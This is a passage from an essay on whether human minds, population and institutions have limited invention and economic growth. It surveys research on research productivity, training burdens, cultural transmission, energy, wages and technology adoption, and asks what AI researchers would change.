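A φ of −2 would also be hard to reconcile with the history of population growth, because growth in Kremer's Malthusian economy stops accelerating at that value. If discovery had always become harder as fast as it does now, the feedback between population and technology would have produced only exponential growth. Existing knowledge may have helped inventors more in the past than it does now, or population may have mattered less than Kremer thought.

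In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) criticize Bloom and colleagues for dividing productivity growth in a period by the number of researchers in the same period. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and can lose its value. These lags make the size of the decline in research productivity less certain. Alston and Pardey draw mainly on American agriculture, one of the leading examples in the original study.

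In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examined separately two questions that Bloom and colleagues had to combine, whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They matched patents to census records of all private-sector American firms with employees for 1977–2021. Research spending tripled over the period, while growth in sales per worker stayed relatively flat. Yet patents per dollar of research rose overall, falling only among publicly traded firms, the group many earlier studies relied on. Even among those firms, citations and "breakthrough" patents per dollar increased.

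Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% later obtained about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s the figure was 4.8%. Firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this relationship did not weaken. Growth not accounted for by patents did decline, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas.

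Patents cover only some ideas, and the correlations don't prove that the spending caused the patents. But the study weakens the inference from falling research productivity to a low φ. If regulation, market structure or slower diffusion is holding growth back, new ideas may be less scarce than the economy-wide figures suggest. Fort and colleagues also cite work by Ekerdt and Wu in which average research productivity falls temporarily because research draws in people who are less suited to it. Romer's original prediction still fails under either explanation, since growth did not rise when research spending tripled.

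### One-off sources of American growth

If long-run growth depends on population growth, steady 2% growth looks too high. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones divides American growth since the 1950s into its sources. The calculation is approximate, and its TFP figures are in labour-augmenting units.

| Source of growth in GDP per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
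| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of workers and other resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to about 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year of schooling raises a worker's productivity by 5–7%. The share of the population in work rose from around 55% in 1950 to 62% as more women took jobs. Less discrimination against women and Black Americans also let more people do the work they were best at. White men's share of doctors and lawyers fell from 94% in 1960 to 62% in 2010.

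The last two rows depend on an assumption. Jones attributes the 1 percentage point left over from the other sources to new ideas. He sets r at one third and labour force growth at 1% a year, so labour force growth accounts for 0.3 points. To explain the rest, the share of people in research must have grown by about 2% a year. That is plausible, since the tripling between 1950 and 1993 works out at about 2.6% a year. The 0.3 points for better use of resources are also uncertain. Another study found that American manufacturing had become worse at allocating resources, though much of that could be measurement error.

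All these sources except population growth are temporary. People can't spend more than their whole lives in school, the share of workers in research can't exceed 100%, and once resources are in their best use, moving them brings no further gain. Schooling has already levelled off among recent generations. If only population growth remained, at 1% a year, incomes would grow by 0.3% a year and take about 230 years to double instead of 35. Jones and the economist John Fernald had earlier calculated that up to 75% of growth over 50 years came from temporary sources, according to Jones's summary in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*.

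On this account, a series of one-off improvements may have kept growth at 2% while the underlying rate was far lower, so the steady record does not show that a modern economy compounds by itself. Without AI or some other new source of research labour, growth would then eventually fall below 2%.

Growth in research labour is already slowing in the rich countries. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4% a year in 1981–2003 and by 2.1% in 2003–2018. Across the OECD countries, growth fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If China and Russia are included, growth hardly slowed, from 3.2% to 3.0%, but some Chinese research helps China catch up without advancing the technological frontier.

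The temporary sources of growth could still last a long time. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work in research. Jones estimates that if China, India and other developing countries raised the number of researchers three- to sevenfold, incomes would eventually be 44% to 91% higher, which could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could add up to another 0.3 points. Much of the shortage of researchers therefore comes from poverty and exclusion, which societies can change.

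### Growth with a shrinking population

Fertility in the rich countries is already low enough for population to fall in the long run. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones models how population affects growth if people remain the only source of ideas. Technology keeps improving forever if the population is constant, though at a falling percentage rate. But if the population shrinks, research labour declines so quickly that all future discoveries add up to a finite amount. Living standards then approach a ceiling while the population falls towards zero, which Jones calls the "Empty Planet" outcome.

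If technology now grows by 1% a year and population starts falling by 1% a year, income per person eventually stops growing at only 60% to 90% above what it is today. The last row of the earlier table shows the lower figure. Even in Romer's more optimistic model, where ideas do not get harder to find, income stops growing at about 2.7 times what it is today. Whether growth continues indefinitely therefore depends on whether women have, on average, slightly more or slightly fewer than about 2.1 children.

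Jones presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. Fertility might recover, or groups that have more children might make up a growing share of the population. But in the version of Jones's model where parents choose how many children to have, a society that waits too long to adopt policies that raise fertility can remain trapped, because even the best policy from then on would leave the population shrinking.

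## Human minds and lifespans as limits on invention

The second premise, that human cognition and biology set the pace of innovation, combines several claims. A single mind works slowly, researchers train for decades and then have short careers, people take a generation to replace themselves, and skills pass imperfectly from one person to the next. These claims are all true, but a human limitation is holding back invention only if easing it would by itself raise the rate of invention.

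More than one limit can bind at once. We can roughly break down research labour, the L in the idea production function, as

research labour = people × share of them in research × share of life spent on it × speed of work

A 10% rise in any one of these raises L by 10%, so showing that one of them held invention back doesn't rule out the others as limits too.

### How fast one mind works

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

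Zheng and Meister separated perception from movement by looking at a contest in which players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study the cube, which has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements. That amounts to 65 bits of information, or about 12 bits per second. Rates for other activities were similar.

| Activity | Bits per second |
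|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The highest figures are about four times the headline number. Zheng and Meister accept this difference because they want to explain a far larger gap, between these figures and the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in. Part of their explanation is that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

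*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. It excludes anything that doesn't affect the outcome, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate also leaves out the unconscious signals that control the body, but accepted it for conscious tasks.

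The estimate of human mental speed is of little use for understanding invention, because it comes from tasks whose correct answers someone already knows. Specifying one useful compound among a million candidates takes only 20 bits, which a person could express in two seconds at the estimated 10 bits per second, but finding out which compound is useful may take a laboratory years. A fixed mental speed also cannot explain why invention sped up between 1700 and 1900, when brains presumably worked as they always had.

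Mental speed could still limit invention. If research consisted only of thinking, researchers who thought twice as fast would do two years' work every year. Doubling their number instead would raise output by only 68% if λ is 0.75, because some of the newcomers would duplicate others' work. But this is an inference from a model, and the gain from faster thinking would be smaller wherever researchers have to wait for experiments.

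### Long training and short careers

Slow minds limit invention most clearly through learning. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Meanwhile, the stock of knowledge keeps growing. Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) argues that each new generation of inventors must therefore either study for longer, which leaves less time to invent, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on others. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip, so they needed a third specialist, Federico Faggin.

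Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999, using a public-records website to find birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at first invention by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialization per decade. Teams grew in all 36 technological categories, and field-switching declined in 34 of them.

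The age figures are the least reliable. The inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample. The records also lack inventors' names before 1975, so he could count people as newcomers only if they first appeared after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time.

In fields that build on more earlier patents, inventors are more specialized and work in larger teams. Yet the average age at first invention is about 29 in almost every field, from nuclear technology to furniture. Jones argues that people avoid fields that require longer training for the same reward, so inventors in fields with more to learn divide up the knowledge instead of training longer.

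The same trend appears over a longer period among the most successful researchers. In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Benjamin Jones studied 547 Nobel Prize winners and 286 inventors from histories of technology. Their average age at their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. An ageing population explains part of the rise. After allowing for this in the American data, Jones estimated that great innovators began active work at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the delay by achieving more when older, so their lifetime potential for innovation fell by about 30%.

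Two further pieces of evidence point to training as the cause. Future Nobel winners who were between their first and final degrees when a world war broke out finished their doctorates about two years late, so they evidently had to make up the lost study. The Second World War also delayed their great achievements by two to three years, but the First had little effect on them. In physics, the age at which researchers made their great achievements fell early in the twentieth century, reached its lowest point in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics displaced much of the older theory, and then rose. New knowledge can apparently reduce the training needed when it makes old knowledge unnecessary.

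Undoing the 30% loss would raise each innovator's lifetime output by 43%, so training time probably did limit invention. But it explains only part of the fall in research productivity. Jones estimates that a typical research worker now adds about 30% as much to productivity as one did in 1900, and attributes nearly half of that decline to shorter careers. But the effects of the different causes multiply. Shorter careers reduce output to 70% of its old level, and other causes must then reduce it to 43% of that lower level to reach 30%. On a logarithmic scale, which treats the causes equally, shorter careers account for about 30% of the decline. On the same scale, they would account for about an eighth of the more than twentyfold fall since the 1930s that Bloom and colleagues reported. Narrower expertise may also have lowered output, but the patent data show how inventors behaved, not how much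 output was lost as a result.

There is little evidence that lifespan itself limits invention. A ten-year-old in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and innovators achieve relatively little after that age. Longer lives would increase invention mainly if they also extended the productive middle years.

### How slowly people reproduce

If every woman raised six children to adulthood and generations were 28 years apart, population would triple each generation, growing by about 4% a year. World population growth peaked at only 2.3% a year because food shortages and disease, and later parents' choices, held it down. Humanity as a whole never reached the limit set by reproductive biology, so a higher limit would not have produced more inventors.

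The delay between birth and invention is a more serious constraint. Inventors typically obtain their first patent at about 29, so a baby boom adds almost nobody to research for three decades. That is how long one cycle of Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas takes, and more food or wealth could not shorten it much.

### How well skills pass from person to person

A society can also lose inventions if too few people learn them well. Henrich (2004) proposed in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this is why Tasmania's technology was simple. After rising seas cut the island off, its people kept using stone tools and even improved them, but bone tools became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

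In Henrich's model, each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better through luck or experiment. The average level of skill then changes each generation by

change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α (alpha) is how far a typical copy falls short, β (beta) is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. With more learners, someone is more likely to match or surpass the original. Skill improves only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577), so the number of people needed rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill. The table compares 800 learners, Henrich's estimate for Tasmania, with 4,000 learners.

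| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.3β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.7β |

The smaller pool still improves the two easier skills but gradually loses the hardest. Population has a weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's, where doubling the population doubles the rate of progress. In Henrich's equation, doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β to each generation's change, whether there are a thousand learners or a million. Like the comparison of isolated regions, his model therefore gives little support to the idea that invention is proportional to population.

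Henrich considered whether the Tasmanians had stopped needing complicated tools in a cold coastal climate. He compared them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate and hunted many of the same kinds of animals. The Fuegians used nets, bows and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

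Other researchers have tested the theory on more societies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared fishing equipment on ten Pacific islands or island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted working parts: a stick for prying off clams scored 1 and a baited crab trap 16. Islands with fewer people had simpler equipment. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found the same pattern among small-scale farmers and herders, even after allowing for the risk of running short of food.

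Laboratory experiments avoid the problem that large and small societies differ in more than size. In a 2013 experiment described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2 to 16. The students learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups lost less knowledge and made improvements more often. Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* also found that larger groups had an advantage, in this case with jigsaw puzzles.

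But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed Derex's data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants built paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations only when people saw one predecessor's work, although those who saw more had better designs to copy. An exploratory analysis suggested that seeing several designs at once had overloaded participants' working memory. If so, progress was limited by each person's capacity to use other people's ideas, and adding people does not increase that capacity.

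In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected both Henrich's model and his account of Tasmania. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen had already simulated groups in which people copy the most common behaviour and found that skill did not depend on population size. Vaesen and colleagues found the same when people copied only their parents.

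Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. If some people copy the best practitioner and the rest copy their parents, his equation gives slower change but the same critical population. The objection is therefore strongest where almost nobody learns from the best. But Henrich's answer is weakened by the equation's implication that copying from parents causes no loss of skill on average, which is an odd assumption in a model of imperfect copying.

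Archaeology provides a stronger objection to the claim that Tasmanians lost skills because they had too few learners. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made them by breaking long bones and grinding the ends, which was easier than making the baskets and bark canoes that Tasmanians produced later. A shortage of learners should have eliminated the hardest skills first. Henrich himself allowed that the Tasmanians might never have had some of the tools they lacked. This criticism doesn't affect Kremer's comparison of isolated regions, which depends on what people had in 1500 and not on what they had lost.

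Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as environmental risk. Only two supported an effect of population: Kline and Boyd's, and the one on farmers and herders, which Mark Collard had worked on before co-writing the critique. Neither study accounted for the division of labour. Larger societies have more full-time specialists, whose extra practice lets them master difficult crafts, so specialization could produce the same correlation. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, from 2023, still calls the hypothesis highly debated and says it may hold better for food producers than for hunter-gatherers.

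Imperfect transmission therefore plausibly limits invention in small, isolated groups, though the evidence is mixed. It probably matters less in societies with writing, where a technique can outlive the last person to practise it. The harder problem for those societies, which Benjamin Jones identified, is that every new researcher has to learn what earlier ones wrote down.

### What happened when more minds became available

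If the supply of minds limits invention, a sudden arrival of trained researchers should increase invention. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger tested this in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), using chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. They compared patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés attracted other researchers to those fields, not because existing inventors became more productive.

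The result was different in mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that Americans working on the same topics then published less, and some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total. A likely reason is that the number of university posts and journal pages hardly grew. The finding is striking because mathematics needs little equipment, so one might expect minds to be its scarcest input.

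Together, the two cases suggest that adding people to a field raises its output when the field has room to expand. Neither measures the worldwide effect, because Germany and the Soviet Union lost the people the United States gained. Papers are also an imperfect measure of discovery, especially when journals limit how many they publish.

Other studies examine how many capable people never became researchers. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patents to tax and school records in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in early mathematics scores explained less than a third of the gap. Contact with inventors seemed to matter, because children who grew up near inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent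 in that technology. Bell and colleagues use the term "lost Einsteins" for people who could have become inventors but did not. The United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families.

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé found a similar loss between countries by following contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries with the same scores. Since the scores measure everyone's ability in the same way, differences in talent are unlikely to explain the gap.

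These losses are large compared with the output lost to longer training. Four times as many inventors would raise research output about 2.8-fold at a λ of 0.75, while undoing the twentieth century's delay in starting careers would add 43% to each innovator's output. The first figure is probably too high, because the additional inventors might be less productive than the present ones or compete with them for posts, as the mathematicians did. Even so, access to education and research jobs limited invention, as biology did, and societies could have had much more invention from the people they already had.

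This undermines premise 2 as a statement about biology, but part of the argument for AI still holds because it depends only on a shortage of working researchers, whatever the cause. The unused talent shows that the shortage was real, and the émigré chemists show that adding researchers can increase invention.

### Which of these limits AI would share

Long training is the biological limit with the best evidence behind it, and the one AI most clearly escapes. A developer can train a model once and then copy it, whereas every human researcher has to learn from scratch. Copying also removes the three-decade wait for a new researcher, although developing a better model still takes time. The speed of human thought is only a plausible limit on invention, but machines need not share it. Zheng and Meister note that organizers of StarCraft matches between people and machines have to limit the machines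 to a human rate of action.

In Henrich's model, all progress comes from variation between learners. If copies never fall short and never vary, α and β are both zero, and skill neither declines nor improves. A million identical AI researchers would lose no skill in copying, but they would have to find new ideas through deliberate exploration, and they might duplicate each other's work more than a million different people would.

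How much AI gains from escaping the training limit depends on why research has become harder. In Benjamin Jones's growth model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as a shortage of easy discoveries, and both would appear in economy-wide data as a low φ. The difference hardly matters for human researchers, but AI would escape only the burden of knowledge. By the estimates above, shorter careers account for between an eighth and a third of the fall in research productivity, and narrower expertise may add to that share.

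## Limits other than human minds: energy, institutions and adoption

Human brains were the same in 1850 as in 1500, yet productivity in England nearly doubled between those dates, according to Bouscasse and colleagues. Historians disagree about what changed. Some point to energy, others to the prices that determined whether a machine was worth buying, and others to the culture and laws under which inventors worked. If any of these held growth back, a shortage of minds was only part of the problem, and similar limits could hold back an economy in which AI does the thinking.

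### When English growth began

Bouscasse and colleagues used wage and population records to date the start of growth to about 1600, after a period of stagnation. From then on, wages were higher than their earlier relationship with population would predict, which is a sign of rising productivity. The estimated speed of growth after 1600 depends on what else the model takes into account.

| What the model allows for | Productivity growth per decade, from about 1600 | From 1810 |
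|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Capital as well | 3% | 16% |
| Capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, in which productivity grew by about 0.2% a year before the industrial revolution and 0.5% during it. They estimated the date of the first change from the data but chose 1810 for the second in advance.

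Productivity was probably growing almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. This is a problem for the well-known argument by the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast that growth became possible after the revolution, when Parliament gained a share of power and property became more secure. Bouscasse and colleagues also found no sharp increase in productivity growth after 1688. Their simplest model leaves a 27% chance that growth began in 1680 or later, but the fuller versions support a start in 1600 more strongly.

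The number of English inventors doesn't explain the timing either. England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, when productivity was stagnant. World population had risen in the meantime, and ideas from abroad reached England, so Kremer's link between people and ideas may still have mattered, but it would not explain why England began to make better use of those ideas around 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues list several developments from around that time, including the spread of printing and literacy, the sale of monastery lands, and a boom in foreign trade that helped London grow from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. They cannot tell from their data which of these mattered most.

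### Coal and the limits of plant energy

The historian E. A. Wrigley explains in an article for VoxEU that growth before the industrial revolution was limited because nearly all energy came from plants. Food and fodder powered people and animals, and wood provided heat, including for smelting metal. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, and the amount of land is fixed. Producing more wool, timber or iron therefore left less land for food. Wrigley argues that making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering the whole of Britain with woodland.

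Coal removed this limit because it is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years. The table shows Wrigley's estimates of yearly energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules.

| Decade | Coal | All other sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–1570 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700–1709 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| 1750–1759 | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 1800–1809 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850–1859 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

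The population grew five and a half times between 1561 and 1851, so energy per person from sources other than coal fell by more than half. People first burned coal to heat homes and salt pans. Learning to smelt iron with it took many decades of trial and error, because impurities in the coal spoiled the metal. Motion still came mostly from muscles until the steam engine could turn heat into mechanical work.

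The productivity estimates support Wrigley's argument. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before the industrial revolution, but by only 0.29% in 1860. Allowing for this change lowers their estimate of productivity growth after 1810 from 16% to 5% a decade, so much of what looks like faster technical progress came from needing less land. But the economy came to need less land because of inventions, above all the steam engine, and Bouscasse and colleagues accept that one could also count this change as productivity growth.

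Energy better explains why growth continued than why it began. Coal had always been in the ground, and it still supplied less than a fifth of England's energy in the first decade of the seventeenth century, when productivity started to rise. But people could not have built a large industrial economy on firewood, however many of them were clever. More minds might have found uses for coal sooner, but growth would then have depended on how fast people could dig mines and build engines as well as how fast they could think.

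### Machines that paid only in Britain

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the industrial revolution happened in Britain because it was profitable only there. Success in foreign trade had raised British wages, he writes in VoxEU, and coal was cheaper on the British coalfields than anywhere else. British firms therefore had a strong reason to replace workers with machines and fuel.

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, tested this on the spinning jenny, a hand-operated machine from the 1760s that let one person spin many threads at once. In his central case, the jenny tripled a spinner's hourly output, lasted ten years, and belonged to a woman who spun for 40% of a full working day. Under these assumptions, it saved 67 full days of labour a year in any country. But a jenny cost 134 days of a spinner's wages in England and 311 in France, and annual repairs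 cost a tenth of that price.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny, in days of a spinner's wages | 134 | 311 |
| Yearly saving after repairs, in days of wages | 53 | 36 |
| Years to recover the price | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Yearly return on the investment | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments at the time returned about 15%. Allen estimates a return of −5.2% in India, where labour was cheaper still, but he had to infer the price of jennies there.

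The spread of the spinning jenny fits these figures. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in workshops with state support. The French knew about the machine, since a government inspector had obtained one from Lancashire in 1771 and had it copied. In the 1780s the French government also sponsored an English-style ironworks in Burgundy. It had ample capital and experienced English engineers, but it failed because coal was too expensive.

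The jenny did not require exceptional minds either. Its inventor, James Hargreaves, was an illiterate weaver, and the machine imitated the movements of a spinner at her wheel. Hargreaves needed about three years to make it work reliably, which Allen estimates cost no more than £500. Allen concludes that nobody in France or India had a reason to develop it, because the finished machine would not have been profitable there.

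The English wage is the weakest part of the calculation. In *Losing the thread*, Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider present archival evidence that English spinners earned little, even compared with other workers. If they earned half of what Allen assumed, his formula gives a return of only about 8%, and the jenny would not have been worth buying. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that their data are of little use for judging the incentive to mechanize, and offered new evidence for his original figures. The dispute concerns wages in one trade, so it matters less for Allen's argument about cheap coal. The French ironworks is good evidence for that argument, because it failed despite having the expertise and the money.

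### Useful knowledge and the freedom to use it

Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, asks why the inventions of the late eighteenth century led to lasting growth when earlier periods of prosperity had ended. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005), he notes that the riches of Venice and the Dutch Republic had disappeared by 1800, and argues that improvement by trial and error alone would eventually have stopped.

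Mokyr's answer is that Europeans began to accumulate and share what he calls "useful knowledge". An article by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings describes two kinds: prescriptive knowledge, which consists of instructions for making something work, and propositional knowledge, which explains why it works. Someone who knows why a recipe works has a better idea of what to try next than someone who can only vary it at random. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025), he demonstrated that innovations need such explanations if each is to lead to another.

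Mokyr credits this change to the "Industrial Enlightenment", a movement whose members believed that knowledge of nature could make production more efficient. They measured and catalogued the properties of materials, often long before anyone understood them, and shared the results with people who could use them. Mokyr concedes that few of the early inventions came directly from science, but he thinks the movement kept progress going in the nineteenth century.

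The evidence for this account is mostly descriptive, so it is hard to say how much growth the movement caused. Allen objects that Hargreaves had no contact with educated society, though he accepts that one exception doesn't refute the theory. The essay *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* contrasts Mokyr's emphasis on the supply of inventions with Allen's emphasis on the demand for them. The two explanations are compatible, since low demand could explain why France ignored the jenny, while a growing supply of knowledge could explain why British machines kept improving.

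Institutions also affect what inventors earn. Charles Jones's simulation of long-run growth attributed a large part of the rise in new ideas to better rewards for inventors. When he removed the twentieth century's improvements in those rewards, the industrial revolution, by which he means large and sustained rises in living standards, came more than 300 years later. This figure, like his other results, depends on rewards that he inferred.

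Mokyr's theory is the closest of these to premise 2, because it treats knowledge as the scarce input. But the eighteenth-century change was in how people gathered and exchanged knowledge.

### Population, schooling and the case of China

The economists Oded Galor and David Weil developed a theory that combines population with education. As in Kremer's model, a larger population produces faster technological progress. Once technology changes fast enough, education becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and send them to school for longer. Better-educated people speed up progress further, and because families are smaller, incomes can rise instead of population. Jones points out that in this theory something like an industrial revolution is inevitable from the beginning.

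This explains how economies stopped being Malthusian better than it explains when growth began. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, higher incomes in England became associated with smaller families only in the late nineteenth century, more than 250 years after productivity started to rise. Literacy had risen long before then, but cheaper books and higher wages may have been the reason.

China is the hard case for any theory that begins with population. If the number of inventors decided where industry began, China should have been first, because it had far more people than England and was also inventive. The wheelbarrow, for example, was in use in ancient China but appears in European sources only in the late twelfth century.

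Bouscasse and colleagues count China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) among history's "efflorescences", long periods of prosperity that eventually faded. Their model shows how such a period can occur in a Malthusian economy. With the slow population response they estimate for England, productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double wages. If that growth stopped, wages would take centuries to fall back. A long period of prosperity could therefore end without an industrial revolution, but the model doesn't explain why productivity growth would stop.

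Allen's explanation is that Chinese inventors faced different prices. In the thirteenth century someone in China built a machine for spinning hemp, but few people adopted it and it fell out of use. Fuel was expensive in China, and potters there built kilns that captured most of the heat by drawing hot air through a series of chambers. English kilns were cheap to build and let much of the heat escape through a hole in the top. The Chinese design was more sophisticated, but inventions that save fuel do not lead towards the steam engine. Allen warns that this does not fully solve the puzzle. Bengal, in India, is a similar case. Its spinners did all their work by hand, and in the mid-eighteenth century it produced about 85 million pounds of cotton cloth a year, when Britain imported about 3 million pounds of raw cotton.

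In *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, Mokyr instead emphasizes politics. He argues that Europe's division into many states made it harder for rulers to suppress innovators than it would have been in a single empire. One case is not enough to tell whether prices or politics mattered more.

Even so, China is less damaging to Kremer's model because its inventions reached other countries. In the early seventeenth century, the philosopher Francis Bacon argued to Europeans that progress was possible, and his examples included the compass, gunpowder and silk, all of which came from China. China's large population therefore probably contributed to the technology that England later used. But having many inventors was not enough to start sustained growth in China itself.

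### From invention to effect

An invention can take a long time to affect the economy. In an essay for Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford traces the history of the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636. Inventors began serious attempts in the 1700s, but some of their machines bruised the grain and others broke. Working models existed by the late 1700s, yet according to one source from 1800, a single workman had built almost all of those in England. The machines were widely adopted only in the mid-1800s, when machine shops could make precise metal parts and railways could deliver the finished machines. That was about two centuries after the first idea and at least half a century after the first working machines.

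Steam also took more than a century to become profitable in countries with expensive fuel. Early eighteenth-century engines burned 45 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, so they made sense mainly where coal was very cheap. By the mid-nineteenth century, engineers had cut this to 2 pounds. Mokyr notes that the inventions after 1760 took a long time to have much effect on GDP per person.

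Electricity followed the same pattern, as the late date of Philippon's American break suggests. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay largely to the way factories were built. At first, owners used an electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, but they often waited to do this until the old building was due for replacement.

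Some inventions were adopted fairly quickly. The spinning jenny spread through Britain within about twenty years because it was cheap, fitted into a cottage and soon paid for itself. Delays were longest when users needed other things first, such as machine shops, railways or new buildings.

A fixed delay postpones faster growth but does not permanently reduce it. If AI produced discoveries ten times faster and each took 40 years to reach the economy, the faster growth would arrive 40 years late but eventually be just as fast. A delay does more harm inside a feedback loop. If the next round of research needs power stations or chip factories that the last round made possible, the time to build them adds to the time each round takes, and growth accelerates more slowly.

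### Can more research loosen these limits?

An idea may achieve little by itself. France obtained the spinning jenny in the 1770s without paying for the research, but gained almost nothing because the machine was unprofitable at French prices. If AI mainly increases the supply of designs, those designs could also achieve little wherever energy, equipment or permission is scarce. Growth would then rise by less than the increase in research effort suggests.

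Crawford answers that growth weakens the limits on further growth. A richer economy can spend more on research, and its better transport and larger markets make inventions more profitable. It also creates institutions to meet new needs, such as the business corporation in the 1600s and the research university in the 1800s. Crawford cannot imagine a gap like the missing wheelbarrow lasting more than a few years today. On this view, limits other than human minds were real but temporary, and faster research would remove them sooner.

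There is good historical evidence that research can ease technical limits. Research made coal usable for smelting, which ended ironmakers' dependence on woodland, and it cut steam engines' fuel use enough to make them profitable in France. A larger research effort in the 1770s might also have produced a spinning machine worth using at French wages. But these changes took decades or more, and much of the work was practical. Hargreaves had the basic idea for the spinning jenny early and spent years getting the parts to work together. Better thinking would have saved some of that time, but there is no good estimate of how much.

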